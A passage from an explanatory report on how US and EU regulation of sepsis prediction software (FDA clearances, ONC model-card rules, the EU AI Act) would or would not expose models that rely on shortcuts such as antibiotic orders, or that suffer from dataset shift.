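No law in the United States or the European Union requires a developer to show that an alert's explanation matches what the model used. Under US law, explanations matter mainly in deciding which software the medical device regulator should review, while under EU law, hospital staff should be able to interpret a model's output. Rules on measured performance are the most likely to expose a faulty sepsis model, but a model that relies on a shortcut can satisfy those too.

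### The US test: can a doctor check the basis?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including software that helps to diagnose or treat disease. Congress exempted some of this software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. To be exempt, software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or signals and patterns from monitoring equipment.
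- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Explanations matter for the independent-review condition. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) recommends that developers state the software's purpose and intended patients, identify its inputs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested it. The software should also show relevant facts about the individual patient and flag missing or unexpected data. FDA expects an adequate plain-language account even when the algorithm is proprietary.

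Much of this information would fit on a model card, but an attribution could help with the part about the individual patient. In one example, FDA says it would regulate a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram as a device, partly because doctors have no information about "the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

A list of attributions would name such variables. But the FDA doesn't ask developers to check that the model relied on those variables. It says some developers may need usability testing, which can show whether doctors understand an explanation but not whether it is faithful. A developer could therefore use a plausible but unfaithful list to support a claim that its product needs no FDA review. That review might have been the first independent check of the model's performance.

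### Why sepsis alerts don't qualify

The FDA lists software that detects sepsis from a patient's medical information and raises an alarm as an example of a medical device, and even a perfect explanation would not exempt it from regulation as one. The agency holds that software for urgent decisions fails the exemption's independent-review condition because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. It adds that automation bias gets worse when people have to act quickly.

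The FDA intends to regulate software that predicts a condition, even if it doesn't diagnose one, when the danger is close. It doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against a program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems from facts such as smoking history and blood pressure, but it does intend to regulate the same program if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

The type of data can also disqualify a product. FDA treats a single blood pressure reading as medical information, but repeated measurements from monitoring equipment as a pattern. One of its examples is an alert that looks for deterioration in hourly oxygen and heart rate readings from the health record. A model that uses an intensive care patient's time series would probably be disqualified for this reason alone, although FDA acknowledges a continuum between single and continuous measurements.

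The argument that doctors lack time to review an explanation is open to question, because sepsis alerts can come hours before onset and a doctor can read a list of five measurements in seconds. But a doctor can't check the list just by reading it. To confirm that a high lactate raised the score, somebody has to change the lactate value and run the model again, which a doctor at the bedside can't do however much time they have.

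Developers have a more practical complaint, that they can't tell which decisions FDA considers time-critical. The law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that FDA still hasn't explained what qualifies. The January 2026 revision moved the limit on urgent uses from the condition about supporting decisions to the one about independent review, but left the agency's overall approach unchanged. A company whose model predicts deterioration over the next three days would have to guess whether FDA considers that urgent.

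The FDA's guidance isn't legally binding, and hospitals were using sepsis software long before the agency authorised any. In 2022, MedTech Dive reported that Epic's tool had no FDA clearance. Silcox told the publication that people had been unsure whether a risk score counted as a device if it predicted sepsis without diagnosing it.

### ImmunoScore and the special controls

In 2024, the FDA authorised Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore. Dark Daily explains that the product went through the De Novo pathway, which is for devices with no equivalent on the market. The decision created a category, 21 CFR 880.6316, that other companies can use.

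Innolitics' *Software Device To Aid In The Prediction Or Diagnosis Of Sepsis* reproduces the category's definition, which covers software that uses algorithms to help staff predict or diagnose sepsis, with or without alarms. Staff are not supposed to rely on the software alone to judge whether a patient has sepsis, or to use it to monitor how a patient responds to treatment. The category is in Class II, for moderate-risk devices. These can be subject to special controls, which are requirements for one kind of device in addition to the general rules on manufacturing, labelling and reporting harm.

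Bayesian Health, a company that grew out of the Johns Hopkins research on TREWS, obtained clearance in this category in April 2026. In the summary that FDA (2026) published with its decision, the company describes the evidence it submitted under the special controls and FDA's general guidance:

- a clinical validation study
- software verification and cybersecurity testing
- usability testing
- tests with altered and missing inputs
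- a plan for monitoring performance after release

The summary doesn't separate what the special controls required from what the general guidance recommended. Nothing on the list tests whether an explanation is faithful.

The two products work very differently. ImmunoScore uses a blood culture order and 22 other inputs to give a single score, and only for patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis and have ordered a culture. Since every patient it scores has a culture order, it can't use the order as a shortcut to tell patients apart. But it also can't warn staff about a patient nobody suspects of having sepsis.

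Bayesian Health's device monitors adults throughout their stay, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis, and updates its prediction within an hour of receiving new data. It covers emergency departments, wards and intensive care, where ImmunoScore has not been validated. Its 115 inputs include medications, procedures and consult orders. If the risk is high enough, staff see a flag that reads "Sepsis Risk High".

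To clear the device, FDA had to find it "substantially equivalent" to ImmunoScore. The company argued that continuous monitoring and a wider group of patients did not raise different questions about safety and effectiveness. That is hard to accept, because monitoring a patient for a week can produce many false alarms, as the tests of Epic's second version showed, while scoring a patient once can produce only one.

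### A missed target

Bayesian Health's validation study covered 7,732 stays by 7,298 adults at four US hospitals. Software first identified the stays that clearly did not involve sepsis, and doctors checked a sample of them. Doctors then reviewed all the other stays, without seeing the software's results, and decided whether and when sepsis had begun. This method is less circular than defining sepsis by orders for cultures and antibiotics, as many studies do.

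| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval | Target set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays with sepsis that had a flag within 24 hours of onset | 185 of 233 (79.4%) | 74.2% to 84.6% | Lower limit above 80% |
| Stays without sepsis that had no flag | 6,715 of 7,499 (89.5%) | 88.8% to 90.2% | Lower limit above 80% |
| Flags that were correct | 221 of 1,895 (11.7%) | 10.0% to 13.2% | None reported |

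The device missed its target for detecting sepsis by a clear margin. It needed to catch about 198 of the 233 cases for the lower confidence limit to exceed 80%. The FDA still cleared it, based on "the totality of device performance", including the accuracy of individual flags.

The summary justifies this by pointing out that only about 3% of patients in the study had sepsis, a smaller share than among ImmunoScore's patients. That is a good reason to expect more false alarms per correct alarm, but it doesn't explain why the device missed 48 cases, because sensitivity doesn't depend directly on how common sepsis is. Sepsis may be harder to detect in patients whom nobody suspects of having it, but the company knew it would be testing such patients when it set the target.

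The results are ordinary compared with other sepsis alerts. The device raised only one flag for every four stays. If we count stays instead of flags, and leave out sepsis patients whose flags all came at the wrong time, 185 of 969 flagged stays (19%) involved sepsis. That is within the range for Epic's second version.

The study aimed to evaluate the device in emergency departments, wards and intensive care, but the summary gives only combined results. Epic's model was least accurate in intensive care at Mass General Brigham, and combined results could hide the same weakness in this device. The summary also reports no statistically significant differences by race, gender, age or ethnicity, but this is weak reassurance because a subgroup with 40 sepsis patients would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

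### What the clearance could have missed

In this study, a flag could count as correct even if it came after sepsis had begun or a doctor had started treatment, because the summary includes flags from the 24 hours "surrounding" onset. Suppose staff had ordered antibiotics before the first flag in 100 of the 185 detected cases. The reported sensitivity would still be 79.4%, but the device would have warned staff before treatment in only 85 of 233 cases, or 36%. The summary gives no lead times and no results for flags that came before treatment, so a hospital can't tell what the actual percentage was.

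The company doesn't say whether the medications its device uses as inputs include antibiotics. If they do, the device could have the same kind of label leakage as Epic's first model. FDA could require companies to report separate results for flags that came before treatment, which would take little extra work because health records contain the times of orders.

The explanation might not expose the problem. Staff can open a page that summarises clinical factors "potentially contributing" to a flag. Suppose an antibiotic order raised the score most, but the page lists the patient's fever and fast pulse instead. Doctors could still understand the page and pass every task in a usability test. The summary reports a usability test but no test of whether the page shows the factors the model used, and the word "potentially" means the company doesn't promise that it does.

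The tests with altered inputs come closer to examining what the model relies on. The company changed inputs to imitate variation in measurements, removed some at different rates, and measured the device's performance. If performance collapsed without lactate results, the model must depend on either the results or the fact that the tests were ordered, but this test wouldn't show which. The summary doesn't give results for individual inputs.

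The monitoring plan is the most useful item for dataset shift. Bayesian Health will track the device's performance per stay and per flag, investigate any decline and report the results to users. Measuring performance requires knowing which patients developed sepsis, so the plan could reveal concept shift, which attributions can't. But the summary doesn't specify how often the company will check, how large a decline would make it act, or who will decide which patients had sepsis, a job that took a team of doctors in the original study.

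Monitoring is much less likely to reveal a shortcut. If the device relies on antibiotic orders, its measured performance will stay the same as long as doctors keep ordering antibiotics when they suspect sepsis.

### The end of the federal model card

US hospitals have also had information about these models through transparency requirements. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, or ONC (2024), sets the rules for certified health record software. Its HTI-1 rule introduced these requirements for software that supports clinical decisions.

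From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give its users 31 "source attributes", which together amounted to a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes them as covering who built the tool and who paid for it, its intended patients, known risks, training data and test performance, and how the developer would maintain and monitor it. Developers also had to apply risk management to these tools.

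The requirements for model cards and risk management both end on 28 December 2026. ONC had proposed dropping them a year earlier as part of HTI-5, a set of cuts to its certification rules. The proposal would have removed 34 of ONC's 60 certification criteria and revised seven, according to the agency's summary, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The final version, published in October 2026, removes only 14, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, but ONC kept its plan to drop both requirements.

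ONC argued mainly that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while caring for patients. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, the agency also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. ONC added that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The government expects savings of $1.55 billion from HTI-5 as a whole, not just from the model card changes. The EHR Association (2026), the trade body for health record developers, welcomed several of the changes but did not mention model cards.

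A large majority of commenters opposed removing the cards. Some pointed out that the main readers were the hospital teams who buy software and oversee its safety. This is a strong reply to ONC's argument. If a card listed antibiotic orders among a model's inputs, a purchasing committee could ask how the model performed before treatment.

Nonalgorithmic notes that many of the tools inside health record software fall outside FDA's device review, so the argument that FDA is responsible for safety is also incomplete. For these tools, the only federal protection left is the nondiscrimination rule, which requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. A hospital could comply fully without noticing that its sepsis model relied on antibiotic orders.

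Still, developers supplied the cards' contents, so the cards were never independent evidence. A card with Epic's own figures for its first sepsis model would have shown much better performance than the model had at Michigan.

Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts. Nonalgorithmic recommends this, and also suggests that hospitals record how often staff override a tool. It gives the example of a Medicare pilot in Texas, where AI approved 62% of requests for treatment. Human review raised the figure to 84%, which means reviewers reversed more than half of the cases the AI had not approved. Records like these can show how often people disagree with a model, although they don't show who was right.

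### The EU's AI Act

In the EU, a sepsis alert must comply with medical device law and, at a later date, the AI Act. The AI Act classes a medical device that uses AI as high-risk if an independent body has to assess it before sale. Device law requires this assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so a sepsis alert would almost certainly be high-risk.

The high-risk rules don't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus came into force in July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

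- 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III of the Act, in fields such as employment, education and essential services
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, a year later than the Act originally required

The EU's governments present the amendments as a way to simplify the rules, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced* welcomes the extra time for companies but calls the settlement on overlap with medical device law a partial compromise.

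Products already on the market when the rules take effect will have to comply only if their makers significantly change the design. A hospital could therefore keep using an older alert for years before the Act's high-risk rules applied to it. The original Act set a final deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which may include many public hospitals.

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, in this case the hospital. The developer must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and the circumstances that could make it less accurate. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe features that help to explain its output. A developer could use attributions for this, but the article doesn't prescribe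 a method or set a standard for faithfulness.

Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limits, notice when something is wrong, interpret its output correctly and override it. They must also be aware of automation bias. These aims are sensible, but they rest on the assumption that people can achieve them with the right information. Jabbour and colleagues' experiment with a biased model gives reason to doubt this.

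Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of a decision that is based on a high-risk system's output, has legal or similarly significant effects on them and, in their view, has harmed their health, safety or rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only to systems listed in Annex III, so a medical device isn't covered merely because it is high-risk.

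However, Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients. A sepsis model that helps decide whom emergency staff see first might fall under Article 86, while the same model on a ward would not. In the invented case of the woman whose beta-blocker hid her fast pulse, the hospital might have to explain how the low risk score had delayed her treatment. But it could arguably meet the requirement by telling her "the software rated your risk as low, so we saw other patients first", without revealing that the model had relied on her pulse.

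The AI Act's rules on data and monitoring would be more likely to catch a faulty model. Article 10 requires developers to examine their data for possible biases and to account for the setting where hospitals will use the system. A company that trained a model in Boston and sold it in Berlin would have to consider how patients and testing habits differ between the two cities. Article 72 requires developers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. Neither article specifically requires a developer to test a sepsis model on scores from before treatment began.

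The AI Act doesn't apply in Great Britain. Since June 2025, British regulations have required device makers to collect and analyse data on how their products perform in use, which could reveal dataset shift. In 2024 the British medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, joined the FDA and Health Canada in publishing voluntary transparency principles for machine learning devices. These recommend communicating a model's logic "when available".

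### Requirements against failures

In the table below, "detects" means complying with the requirement would itself reveal the failure, and "helps" means compliance would give someone information they could use to find it. The FDA rows describe the evidence in Bayesian Health's clearance.

| Requirement | Reliance on a shortcut | Dataset shift |
|---|---|---|
| US independent-review condition | Neither, since sepsis alerts can't qualify | Neither |
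| FDA: clinical validation | Neither, unless it counts only flags before treatment | Helps, by giving results to compare with later ones |
| FDA: altered and missing inputs | Helps, if the developer reports individual inputs | Helps, by showing which changes would do harm |
| FDA: usability testing | Neither | Neither |
| FDA: monitoring plan | Neither, while staff habits stay the same | Detects it, if somebody records outcomes accurately |
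| US model card (until 28 December 2026) | Helps, if the card names the input | Helps, by describing the original patients |
| EU Article 10: data | Helps, if the developer looks for signs of staff behaviour | Helps, by comparing the training data with the intended setting |
| EU Article 13: transparency | Helps, if the explanation is faithful | Helps, by describing when accuracy may fall |
| EU Article 14: oversight | Helps, if staff recognise the shortcut | Helps, if staff notice that the alerts have changed |
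| EU Article 72: monitoring | Neither, while staff habits stay the same | Detects it, if somebody records outcomes accurately |
| EU Article 86: right to explanation | Helps after harm has occurred, if the article applies and the explanation is detailed enough | Neither |
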